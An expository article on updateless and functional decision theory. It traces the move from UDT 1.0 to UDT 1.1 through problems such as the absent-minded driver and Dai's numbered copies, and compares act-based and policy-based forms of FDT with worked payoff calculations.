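Dai pointed out that UDT is essentially equivalent to planning-optimality in problems like this. Suppose the driver's algorithm, S, can return any probability of continuing. The world-program runs S on the same input at both exits. If S returns p, the program's average payoff is 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, so S returns 2/3 without requiring a probability that the driver is at the first exit.

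The result agrees with one of the two principles that Piccione and Rubinstein found in conflict, which says that someone who has chosen the best plan doesn't have to check it again unless his information or preferences change. Dai asked why economists hadn't simply recommended recalling or recomputing the best plan at each exit. His guesses included that the answer was too simple to publish, or that it seemed too alien for people to put into practice.

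He wasn't entirely satisfied with UDT's solution either, because it doesn't use the driver's beliefs about where he is. But UDT can make good bets without those beliefs. An updateless passenger would add up his wins and losses on each possible trip, find that buying a ticket at every intersection gains $5 on average, and buy. He makes the same decision as a thirder without considering which intersection he is at.

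Dai also asked what TDT would do, but the question remained open because the theory wasn't specified formally enough for him to apply it. A TDT agent would treat both exits as places where the same computation runs, so its two choices would vary together, as in the top row of the table of answers. It would then need a rule for updating on being at an exit now. If it updates only on reaching at least one exit during the trip, its beliefs don't change, because that happens whatever it does, and it continues with probability 2/3. Halfer credences also lead to 2/3, while thirder credences lead to about 0.53. Yudkowsky's 2009 formula doesn't include a rule for assigning these credences, so the theory as published doesn't settle the answer.

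### Probabilities and random strings

When S returns a probability, it is enough for UDT 1.0 to choose a single act. S receives the same input at both exits, so its output for that input is the driver's whole policy.

In Dai's version of the program, S can return only "exit" or "continue". The program gives S a random string i at the first exit and an independent random string j at the second. The payoff is 0 if S(i) is "exit", 4 if S(i) is "continue" and S(j) is "exit", and 1 if both are "continue". Dai's solution was that S should return "exit" for any third of its possible inputs.

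In the smallest version that can do this exactly, there are three equally likely strings, A, B and C.

| Number of strings on which S continues | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 1 |

Suppose S receives A and must choose an output for A alone. If it continues on both B and C, it should exit on A, which raises the payoff from 1 to 4/3. If it continues on only one of them, it should continue on A. The best output for A therefore depends on what S returns for strings it hasn't received, and UDT 1.0 has no step for choosing those outputs. If S assumed that it would give the same answer to all three strings, it would compare a payoff of 1 for continuing with 0 for exiting, continue every time and end up at the motel.

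A reader asked how UDT arrives at the one-third solution. Dai answered that UDT considers every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best. The algorithm he had posted in August compared outputs for only one input. He was already optimizing a whole policy in September, five months before a problem about numbered copies led him to add this to the algorithm as UDT 1.1.

The same dependence appears without random strings if the driver has some idea of where he is. In the same discussion, Dai analyzed a driver who sees a hint at each exit saying "first" or "second". In one version, the hints are correct at both exits on 20% of trips. On another 40% he sees "first" at both, and on the remaining 40% he sees "second" at both. Let p be his chance of continuing when he sees "first" and q his chance when he sees "second". The expected payoff is:

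0.2 × (4p − 3pq) + 0.4 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4q − 3q²)

Because of the term containing pq, the best p depends on q and the best q depends on p. The best p is 1 − q/4, and the best q is 2/3 − p/4. Both conditions hold only at p = 8/9 and q = 4/9, where the payoff is about 1.42, compared with 1.33 without the hints. A driver who sees "first" can't calculate p from that hint alone, because he also needs to know what he would do if he saw "second".

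## February 2010: from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1

Dai had assumed that an agent following UDT 1.0 would arrive at the best policy even though it chooses one output at a time, because the rule accounts for how that output is linked to the outputs of the agent's other instances. In February 2010, he described a problem where this fails and named the corrected rule UDT 1.1.

### The numbered copies

Omega tells an agent that the agent has just been copied and that the two copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses option A or option B, without communicating with the other. If they choose different options, each gets $10; otherwise they get nothing. Both copies run the same algorithm, S, and want to maximize the total payout.

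Suppose a copy learns that its number is 1. Under UDT 1.0, it compares what would follow from S(1) = A with what would follow from S(1) = B. The payoff also depends on S(2), so the copy must judge how S(2) varies with S(1).

It could take S(1) = A to imply S(2) = A and, by symmetry, S(1) = B to imply S(2) = B. Both options would then appear to be worth nothing, although $20 is available.

It could instead take S(1) = A to imply S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B then implies S(2) = A, and both options appear to be worth $20. The copy has no reason to prefer either, so it might as well choose A. But the other copy finds the same tie, breaks it the same way and also chooses A.

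Treating the other copy's choice as an independent coin toss doesn't help either, because it also produces a tie.

| What the copy assumes about the other | Apparent total from A | Apparent total from B | What both choose | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It chooses the same option | $0 | $0 | A | $0 |
| It chooses the other option | $20 | $20 | A | $0 |
| It is equally likely to choose either | $10 | $10 | A | $0 |

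If each copy broke the tie by tossing a coin, they would choose different options half the time and average $5 each. They can do better by using their numbers, the only thing that distinguishes them.

Several readers found the problem easy. One chose A for copy 1 because the matching 1 = A, 2 = B had occurred to him unprompted, so he expected it to occur to his copy too. Another rejected the appeal to symmetry, since 1 and 2 are different inputs and 1 goes more naturally with A. Dai replied that he was asking whether an algorithm built to handle every decision problem could find the right answer by considering logical correlations alone, not whether someone could find it. One reader suggested removing the natural matching by replacing A and B with two meaningless words and having Omega warn that it may have listed them in a different order for the other copy.

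Dai suspected that TDT had the same flaw, but he didn't know the theory well enough to be sure.

### Choosing the policy first

An agent following UDT 1.1 first works out the expected utility of every policy it could implement, without using its input, and picks the best. It then looks up the act that this policy assigns to its input. The numbered-copies problem has four policies.

| Policy | On input 1 | On input 2 | Total payout |
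|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $20 |
| 4 | B | A | $20 |

Policies 3 and 4 tie, and the agent takes whichever comes first in its list. Both copies use the same list, so both settle on policy 3. Copy 1 therefore chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10. Under UDT 1.0, the copies also broke ties in the same way, but they were choosing between acts, so both chose the same act.

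In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), Tyrrell McAllister wrote both versions in the same notation. X is the input, Y is a possible output, and f is a policy, which maps every input to an output. E is a combination of execution histories for the world-programs, and U(E) is its utility. M is the agent's mathematical intuition, which supplies the probabilities.

- **UDT 1.0:** on input X, return the Y that maximizes EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E).
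- **UDT 1.1:** find the mapping f* that maximizes EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E). On input X, return f*(X).

M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm returned Y on input X, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implemented f. The second sum doesn't contain X, so both copies calculate the same value for every policy. McAllister points out that an agent that remembers f* never needs to calculate another expected utility.

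Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 has to estimate how copy 2 will act if S(1) = A, and neither Dai nor McAllister specified how M should do this. The second formula also leaves M nothing to estimate in this problem, because a policy fixes both outputs.

### Could a better intuition have saved UDT 1.0?

McAllister himself wasn't convinced the problem required a new rule. In a later discussion, he constructed a mathematical intuition with which UDT 1.0 succeeds. Copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, so it expects $20 from A and nothing from B. Copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, so it chooses B. Both are right, and they collect the $20.

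Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had decided what the copies should do and then given them beliefs that led them to do it. The same method could "prove" that UDT 1.0 makes the best choice in any problem, or the worst. Nesov thought a mathematical intuition had to be a general algorithm that works out what follows from the agent's output, and that nobody should fill in its answers separately for each game.

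McAllister replied with three conditions that don't mention which outcome is best:

- The intuition is certain about what would follow from each output.
- The agent gets the utility it expected.
- If someone interfered with the algorithm to change one output and left the other alone, the result would be what the intuition had predicted for that change.

He checked every case and found that only two intuitions meet all three conditions. One leads to policy 3 and the other to policy 4, so both win.

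Together, the conditions require each copy to be right about the other's choice and to hold that choice fixed while considering its own. Each copy's act is then a best reply to the other's, which makes the pair of acts a Nash equilibrium. If the copies don't randomize, the only equilibria in Dai's problem are the two winning policies. In a problem that also has a bad equilibrium, the conditions would allow the copies to choose it. McAllister expected his third condition to need something "far more subtle" for other problems.

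Nesov also asked which of the two surviving intuitions the agent would have. McAllister suggested choosing by alphabetical order, as UDT 1.1 does with tied policies. The agent's builder would then make the choice that UDT 1.1 leaves to the agent. Nesov thought that an intuition with no grounds for preferring one solution should be uncertain between them, though he allowed that a slight lean toward one might be enough to decide between them.

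### Local and global optima

UDT 1.0 can also fail when one solution is clearly better than the others. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe an agent that must press either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. It knows these payoffs throughout.

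Suppose the agent is on its second turn and assigns probability g to having pressed green on the first, whatever it does now. Pressing green is worth $10g and pressing red is worth $5(1 − g), so green is better only if g is above 1/3. An agent whose prior makes red likely enough will press red both times and collect $5. If the two turns looked identical, UDT 1.0 would press green, because a single output would decide both.

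Always pressing red is a local optimum, meaning the agent can't improve the policy by changing its act at just one observation. Switching to green on one turn would reduce the payoff from $5 to nothing. The global optimum, always pressing green, is the policy with the highest expected utility. Always choosing $10 in the coin game is another local optimum. Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* compares such cases to games in which all the players want the same thing but can still be stuck in a poor Nash equilibrium. An updateless agent is in a similar position if we think of it as a separate player at each observation. UDT 1.1 avoids the problem by comparing whole policies.

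Players can also coordinate without comparing whole policies. In 2018, Taylor analyzed players who share a payoff and practice a game many times. In each round, one randomly chosen player may switch to a random act, and is less likely to switch if the last payoff was high. If good payoffs make switching rare enough, the group eventually spends almost all its time at the best outcomes, even though each player only adjusts its own act. But the players may take longer to find the best outcome when switching is rarer. The method also fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players want different things and mostly end up defecting.

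### Reaching an equilibrium or selecting one

Demski and Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, disagreed in 2018 about what Dai had fixed. Demski saw UDT 1.1 as a way to select among equilibria. In Taylor's framework, the best policy is always an equilibrium, so choosing the best policy means choosing one equilibrium over the others. Slepnev had suggested that agents could solve Dai's problem with a rule for breaking ties, and Demski asked whether that wasn't already UDT 1.1.

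Slepnev answered that every decision theory needs some way to break ties. He thought UDT 1.0 handled observations wrongly, and he gave two games to separate this fault from the problem of equilibrium selection. In both games, Alice and Bob sit in different rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

In the first game, both players win $100 if they both press button 1, $200 if they both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. Alice and Bob have the same information, so if they run the same algorithm, its output determines both choices. UDT 1.0 finds that "press button 2" is worth $200 and chooses it.

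In the second game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press. The two instructions may be the same or different. Both players win $500 if they both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, so the players don't have to choose between equilibria, but Slepnev argued that UDT 1.0 still can't reach it.

His argument assumes an agent that acts on proofs. Under UDT 1.0, such an agent looks for provable statements of the form "if every instance of me that receives this observation does X, the payoff is Y". If the experimenter tells Alice to press button 1, she can reason only about players who received that instruction. Bob may have been told to press button 2, and then her supposition doesn't cover what he does, so she can't easily prove that obeying leads to any particular payoff. Under UDT 1.1, she considers the policy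 "press whichever button the experimenter names", which covers both players, and can prove that it pays $500.

Demski thought UDT 1.0 should handle the second game too, since obeying looks better unless Alice believes that her obeying makes Bob less likely to obey. With probabilities instead of proofs, the case for obeying is even stronger. Let q be the chance that Bob obeys if Alice does, and r the chance that he obeys if she doesn't.

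- Obey: 500q + 100(1 − q) = 100 + 400q
- Disobey: 100r

The first figure is always at least $100 and the second is always at most $100. They are equal only if Alice is certain that Bob will do the opposite of whatever she does. If she believes anything else, she obeys under UDT 1.0.

The instructed-buttons game therefore separates the two versions only for agents that rely on proofs. Slepnev acknowledged that the difference might blur once agents used a mathematical intuition, but said one would have to formalize the intuition to find out. Demski doubted that UDT 1.0 could be trusted even in the first game, because it succeeds only if it happens to believe that the two choices are correlated. The red and green buttons example supports Demski's account for agents that use probabilities, since such an agent can evaluate either button but may still settle on the worse of two equilibria.

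### The number of policies

The main drawback of UDT 1.1 is the number of policies an agent has to compare, which is the number of acts raised to the power of the number of observations. If an agent chooses between two acts at each of ten steps, and sees one of two signals between steps, it could find itself in 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different situations. It therefore has 2¹⁰²³ policies, about 9 followed by 307 zeros. An agent following UDT 1.0 compares only two acts in the situation it reaches, though evaluating them may still be hard.

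| Steps | Possible situations | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

No shortcut that skips some policies works for every problem, because for any policy one can imagine an environment that rewards that policy and punishes all others.

Demski and colleagues conclude that nobody could build a powerful agent that chooses its responses to every situation in a single computation. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when a situation arises. They therefore prefer to work with UDT 1.0, although it is harder to prove that a UDT 1.0 agent would want to keep its own decision rule.

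They study agents whose actions can change how they will respond to other observations. They assume that the payoff depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. An agent following UDT 1.1 then never strictly prefers to modify itself, because a policy without the modification produces the same behavior. Their simplest proof for UDT 1.0 also assumes that if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, the agent judges each of that policy's acts to be at least as good as its own. This assumption rules out the red-button trap. An agent that could fall into such traps would have an incentive to modify itself toward UDT 1.1.

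Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it means the agent takes for granted that its own decisions are good. They also prove a version in which the agent reasons about its own decision rule without knowing which acts the rule will select, but it must still estimate the value of a future choice as well as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

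### Different code and different goals

Dai presented his correction only for agents with the same source code and the same preferences. Without shared code, two agents may list the policies in different orders and break the tie in opposite ways. One reader imagined that Omega labels one agent with a spade and the other with a club. If their code differs, the agents may not put the two symbols in the same order. Some readers proposed using the conventional order of the suits, but disagreed about what it was. One reader found 4,090 search results for "spades, hearts, diamonds, clubs" and 2,950 for the reverse.

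Slepnev's 2018 proposal weakens the requirement of shared code. He suggested that players with the same goals should follow the simplest Nash equilibrium that gives them the highest possible expected utility. They don't need identical programs, as long as each is rational enough to do this. A reader pointed out the advice can be bad if the other players have settled on something else, and Slepnev agreed that a player is only justified in *assuming* that the others will follow the same rule.

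Agents with different goals are harder to handle. In another of Dai's examples, two agents each choose C or D and get nothing if they choose the same option. If they choose differently, the one who chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. If each agent ranks the possible pairs of choices by its own payoff, each favors the pair in which it alone chooses D, so both choose D and get nothing. Dai saw no principled way for agents that can't randomize to decide which of them should accept 4.

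He had hoped that agents with different preferences could reach a good and fair outcome by pursuing their own goals while considering logical correlations. The numbered copies made him pessimistic about this, because correlations alone weren't enough even for copies that wanted the same thing. He suggested that one might have to specify a fair way of merging preferences explicitly, and work out at the same time how to get agents to join in.

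### Which facts count as input

UDT 1.1 sets the agent's input aside while it chooses a policy, so someone has to decide what counts as input. A reader of Dai's post objected that a copy that has seen the number 1 can choose only S(1), not S(2). McAllister replied that the copy receives the number without looking at it. It chooses a policy, then looks at the number and does what the policy says.

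The reader also worried about agents whose goals depend on the input. Suppose Omega will destroy copy 1 if the letters match and copy 2 if they differ. A copy that knew its number and cared about its own survival would want to choose at random, so that the other couldn't exploit it. McAllister thought such cases made it more important to choose before seeing the input. An agent that expects an observation to change its preferences has good reason to decide while it still has its current ones.

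They eventually agreed that the input is whatever information the agent hasn't yet received or processed. Information it has already processed is part of its code, and may affect its probabilities and goals. The order of events therefore matters. In Dai's story, the agent learns its number before it hears the rules of the game. If it has already processed the number by then, the two copies no longer run the same program, so they can't assume they will make the same calculation.

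The choice can also change an agent's decision. Dai analyzed a variant of the transparent boxes in which Omega also looks at a digit of π that the agent doesn't know. Omega puts the million in the box if either it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full or the digit is 0, but not both. The agent wants the digit to be 0 as much as it wants a billion dollars, and it sees a full box.

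If the agent treats the full box as a settled fact, it reasons that taking both boxes would mean Omega had predicted this, so the box could be full only because the digit is 0. Taking both then appears to bring the agent something worth a billion dollars, even though its choice can't affect π. If the full box is an input, the agent leaves it out of the calculation and keeps the probability of a 0 at 1/10 whatever it does. Assuming it takes both boxes whenever it finds the big one empty, the expected payouts are:

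- Take one on a full box: 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,100
- Take both on a full box: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The billion adds the same amount to both lines, so the agent takes one box.

A commenter worried that this approach builds the answer into the setup. Whoever writes the world-program decides which facts are inputs, which are fixed, and whether Omega's prediction varies with the agent's output. A slightly different program, in which the prediction uses a fixed copy of the agent's code, leads to two-boxing. Dai replied that a complete agent wouldn't depend on such choices. Its input would contain all its memories and sensory data, including Omega's explanation of the game, and it would consider every possible world-program. This settles what counts as input, but a policy would then have to cover every set of memories the agent could have. In the worked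 examples, the input is usually a single message, which keeps the number of policies small.

### UDT1.01

In *UDT1.01* (2024), a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Diffractor looks for a rule between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. The rule chooses one act at a time, like UDT 1.0, but uses an estimate of what the agent would do in other situations.

The first step is to consider only problems in which changing one act always has the same effect on the probabilities of later observations, whatever the agent does elsewhere. The agent then needs to know only how its act in each situation influences every other situation, rather than the effects of every whole policy. According to Diffractor's *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, this takes roughly |A| × |O|²ⁿ numbers, where |A| is the number of acts, |O| is the number of possible signals at each step and n is the number of steps. With two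 acts, two signals and ten steps, that is about two million. If the agent tracks only how each act affects its overall expected utility, the figure falls to about |A| × |O|ⁿ, or 2,048. Similarly, a person might know that refusing to reveal secrets tends to work out well without being able to list the occasions when it helps.

This restriction doesn't make the best act independent of the rest of the policy. Diffractor illustrates the difficulty with a game in which the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is ready. The chance that the monster is ready equals p, the agent's own probability of fighting. The expected payoff is:

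0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. To decide whether to fight, the agent needs to estimate how likely it is to fight.

In Diffractor's solution, the agent estimates its own policy, works out which act it would be best to make slightly more likely, and performs that act. In this game, it fights if it thinks p is below 1/4 and plays safe if it thinks p is above 1/4. If it learns to predict itself well, its estimate should stay near 1/4, and it will fight about a quarter of the time. The method moves toward a local optimum and may miss the global one. For example, with the red and green buttons, an agent using this method would still press red if it thought it was unlikely to press green on its other turn.

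The full rule adds up an act's ordinary effects on the future, its effects on the past (as when a hitchhiker's payment in town affects whether the driver picks him up), and its effects on branches that didn't happen (as in counterfactual mugging). It also adds a term that corrects for mistakes an earlier self expected its later self to make. One such mistake is overlooking the special power of an early commitment, for example against an opponent who can see commitments but can't predict later choices.

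The agent's beliefs about these effects change as it thinks, so *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* must also specify which beliefs to use. For effects on the future, the agent uses its present beliefs. For effects on the past, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self that expected to be affected. For effects on other branches, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that didn't yet know which branch it would be in. In the mugging, that is the agent just before it learned how the coin landed, because an earlier self would have known less and a later one would already know the coin hadn't landed heads.

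The agent weighs its earlier selves' interests against the ordinary consequences of its act, and can break a commitment if those consequences matter far more than the earlier self expected. Diffractor gives the example of a promise that is important enough to keep when one life is at stake but not when the whole world is.

Diffractor reported a proof that, in any situation the agent could have planned for, using slightly more of UDT1.01 improves its expected results at least as much as using slightly more of any other algorithm. The proof relies on assumptions Diffractor found worryingly strong. UDT1.01 also needs a source of beliefs, and Diffractor couldn't get it to work with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time. Diffractor planned ten posts and promised the UDT1.01 algorithm in the eighth, but the sequence's index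 lists only the first five.

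## 2015 to 2017: the rule restated as functional decision theory

UDT differs from CDT in how it treats observations and in what it supposes when it evaluates an option. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein separated these two ideas, calling the first "policy selection" and the second "logical counterfactuals", and asked what each could achieve. Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares built FDT around logical counterfactuals and discussed policy selection only in two footnotes. The rule they published therefore has the same form as UDT 1.0, which Dai had already corrected.

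### What each idea repairs

Policy selection is enough to handle the blackmailer who releases a computer virus only if he expects the agent to pay. A CDT agent that compares policies before seeing the virus chooses to refuse.

Choosing a policy instead of an act doesn't help a causal reasoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical agent. Neither player observes anything, so a policy is just an act, and the causal reasoner still treats the other player's choice as fixed and defects. If it could rewrite itself before being copied, it would make itself cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change and each would get 2 instead of 1. It would decline the same change after being copied. At that point, only logical counterfactuals would lead it to cooperate.

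In a third story, which Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, causal policy selection fails too. The researcher has stolen the agent's original source code, and the agent can modify itself to refuse payment before he decides whether to release the virus. But a causal reasoner assumes it cannot influence the researcher's model of the old code. If that model leads him to expect payment, he will release the virus anyway, and an agent that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. A causal reasoner might even pay $49 million to avoid the modification. An agent that uses logical counterfactuals reasons that the model will make the same choice it does, so it binds itself to refuse and the blackmail never happens.

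| Problem | CDT, acting after the observation | CDT, choosing a policy | Policies with logical counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus blackmail | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with an identical agent | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Retro blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

Policy selection can also correct a mistake that EDT agents make. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent finds out whether the scandal is real. He then asks for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. An EDT agent that receives this request pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. If it compared policies using its prior, it would expect these losses:

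- Pay when asked: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- Refuse when asked: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

It would then refuse without having to give up evidential reasoning.

### The rule as printed

The 2017 rule is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

- **x** is what the agent has observed, and **a** is one of its available acts.
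- **P** is the agent's probability distribution. It covers the results of computations, such as 6288 + 1048, as well as physical events.
- **G** is a graph of what depends on what, both causally and logically.
- **V** is the utility of the outcome, and **E** is its expected value under P.
- **do** is Pearl's intervention, the same operation that a CDT agent applies to its physical act.

On the left side of the equation, "FDT(P, G, x)" is the act the agent chooses. Inside the "do", it is the name of a node in the agent's model that represents this choice before the agent has made it. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the inputs in the second case to distinguish the two. The model therefore contains a node whose name refers to the model itself. This does not make the computation circular, because the agent needs only the node's name, not its value. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows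 how to build data structures that describe themselves in this way.

In the same notation, CDT is:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

A CDT agent intervenes on its physical act and conditions on its observation x, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function and uses x only to identify which output to intervene on. If the FDT agent saw y instead of x, it would intervene on FDT(P, G, y) and leave its probabilities unchanged. The rule as printed is therefore act-based and updateless.

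The paper is not entirely clear about whether FDT conditions on the observation x. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a LessWrong post, points out that the general formula for expected utility includes x for all three theories. In the transparent boxes problem, Yudkowsky and Soares also print "OBS = full" beside the intervention, but their arithmetic shows that they do not condition on it. When they evaluate taking both boxes, they give the $1,001,000 payoff a weight of 0.01, because the predictor fills the box for a two-boxer only by mistake. An agent that conditioned on seeing a full box would give it a weight of 1.

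Another of their examples shows how far an FDT agent will go in ignoring what it has seen. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a damaging secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing therefore costs $900 on average, while an agent that pays always loses $1,000. The FDT agent refuses even after the demand arrives, although it knows that it is facing one of the rare mistakes and will lose the million. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent pays, presumably a misprint for 0.11%.)

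### The form in the footnotes

In the two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent compares policies. They don't print a formula for it, but adapting their rule gives:

π* = the policy π that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = π))

The agent then performs π*(x), so this form has the same shape as UDT 1.1.

According to the first footnote, the choice between acts and policies matters in "certain multi-agent dilemmas" but makes no difference in the paper. In the second, the two authors write that, as far as they can tell, it matters only in such dilemmas, so they set it aside "for ease of exposition". MacDermott and colleagues later made the opposite simplification by treating FDT as always selecting a whole decision rule.

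The footnote limits the difference between the printed rule and the policy form to multi-agent dilemmas. For the red and green buttons, this is correct only if the agent's earlier self counts as a second agent. In that problem, a single agent presses a button twice and has forgotten the first press by the second. Under the printed rule, it may press red both times for $5, because it holds the output for the other turn fixed. Under the policy form, it presses green both times for $10.

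The notation for the policy form also varies. Some people write the chosen policy as FDT(P, x) and then apply it to x. Including x in the first step does no harm if the calculation ignores it. But if x is part of the node's name, an agent that saw "1" would intervene on the policy it chooses after seeing "1" and hold fixed the policy it chooses after seeing "2", so it would coordinate with its other instance no better than before. The agent should therefore use x only in the last step, when it applies the policy, as in UDT 1.1.

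### The numbered copies under FDT

Dai's numbered copies, who get $10 each if they choose different letters, show what the printed rule loses by comparing acts. The copy that sees "1" intervenes on FDT(P, G, 1). If the graph has no arrow from this node to FDT(P, G, 2), the copy's beliefs about the other output stay the same. Let r be its probability that the other copy chooses A. The expected totals are:

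- Choose A: $20 × (1 − r)
- Choose B: $20 × r

Each copy therefore picks the letter it thinks the other is less likely to pick. If P treats the two inputs alike, both copies pick the same letter and get nothing. They succeed only if P already favors A for one copy and B for the other, the kind of arrangement Nesov called cheating.

Adding an arrow between the two outputs can let the copies win. Suppose the graph has copy 2 always choosing the opposite of copy 1. Copy 1 then expects $20 from either letter and takes A because it comes first. Copy 2's intervention cuts the arrow, so copy 2 has to rely on its beliefs about copy 1. If it has worked out that copy 1 takes A, it chooses B and they win.

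However, nothing in the story justifies this arrow. A function can return any combination of outputs for two different inputs, so neither output depends on the other. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* makes this argument about a similar case. A shared ancestor wouldn't let the agent influence one output through the other either, because intervening on an output cuts the arrow to it from the ancestor. The agent has to intervene on something upstream of both outputs, as it does in the policy form.

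The post's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its clone. A random process makes one a guard and the other an inmate, and each learns its own role.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

According to the post, an agent following the printed rule defects in either role because it treats the other role's output as fixed. The agent would do better with a policy of always cooperating, so FDT would not recommend itself. A reader replied that the policy form solves the problem. The post's author agreed, but was "a little disappointed" that the paper hadn't used that form.

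This argument seems to leave out half of the calculation. An agent that doesn't update on its role still assigns probability 1/2 to being the inmate. In that case, its clone is the guard and acts on the output for "guard". If the agent cares only about its own payoff, it should value that output as follows.

| Output for "inmate" | Cooperate as guard | Defect as guard |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5 | ½ × 6 + ½ × (−5) = 0.5 |
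| Defect | ½ × (−4) + ½ × 5 = 0.5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5 |

Cooperating as guard is better in both rows, and the same calculation favors cooperating as inmate. The rule as printed therefore leads to cooperation unless the agent already takes its role as given. Dai's problem is a better test, because his copies can fail even though they want the same thing and do not update.

### Surgery or conditioning

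UDT and FDT each have a version that chooses acts and a version that chooses policies. Matching versions of the two theories differ mainly in how the agent works out what follows from its output.

| | Conditioning on a logical fact | Surgery on a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an act | UDT 1.0 | FDT as printed |
| Chooses a policy | UDT 1.1 | FDT's policy form |

A UDT agent treats "my source code returns Y on input X" as a statement it is uncertain about, and conditions on it much as an EDT agent conditions on its act. LessWrong quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's focus on graphs. Dai has said that conditioning seems simpler to him and that he knows of no compelling argument for the alternative.

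Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the risk of conditioning with an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If the agent learned that it had taken the $1, it should infer that it had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But while it is still considering taking the $1, it should conclude that doing so would leave it $99 poorer than taking the $100. An intervention cuts the arrows into the decision, so the agent doesn't infer a good reason from the choice it is considering. Intervening also works when the agent is certain of its choice, whereas conditioning on any other choice would mean conditioning on an event with probability zero.

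Surgery requires a graph of logical dependencies, which somebody has to supply. When Soares and Fallenstein considered a graphical version of UDT in 2015, they asked how an agent would recognize its own algorithm in another programming language, and how it could represent an opponent who copies its choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which presents FDT to philosophers, acknowledges that the theory needs an account of "algorithmic similarity". Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to calculate probabilities under an impossible supposition.

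Yudkowsky and Soares found that an agent can't avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function, instead of what would happen if its own function returned something else. The predictor in Newcomb's problem models the function the agent actually uses, so to keep the prediction in line with the choice, the agent would still have to imagine that this function behaved differently.

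*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* suggests finding matching computations by the ordinary methods people use to decide whether two processes compute the same function, with as much rigor as the stakes require. An agent that finds no match would fall back on CDT. This gives an agent a starting point, but its decisions would depend on how well it finds matches.

Soares and Fallenstein also described a version of UDT that uses neither graphs nor probabilities. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through its policies and looks for a proof that adopting the policy would lead to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. In retro blackmail, the best outcome is losing nothing. The agent can prove that refusing leads to this outcome, because the researcher's model would refuse too, so the agent refuses.

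This method can go wrong because a false assumption implies anything. Suppose a program always returns "low", although "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Because the program never returns "medium", someone using the method to find its best option can prove the statement "if the program returns 'medium', it earns 3", and may conclude that "medium" is best. An agent applying the method to its own choice avoids this error. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it could also prove that the policy led to the best outcome. It might then adopt that policy, contradicting the proof.

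Yudkowsky and Soares left conditioning open in their own paper, where another footnote describes an evidential version of FDT. In this version, the agent conditions on the statement that its function returns a. They say they use a graph because they lack a definition of conditional probability that works for false logical statements.

On the standard puzzles, UDT 1.0 agrees with the printed form of FDT, and UDT 1.1 agrees with the policy form, because the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's output under either method. But the act forms can disagree when two outputs are correlated through a shared ancestor and neither depends on the other.

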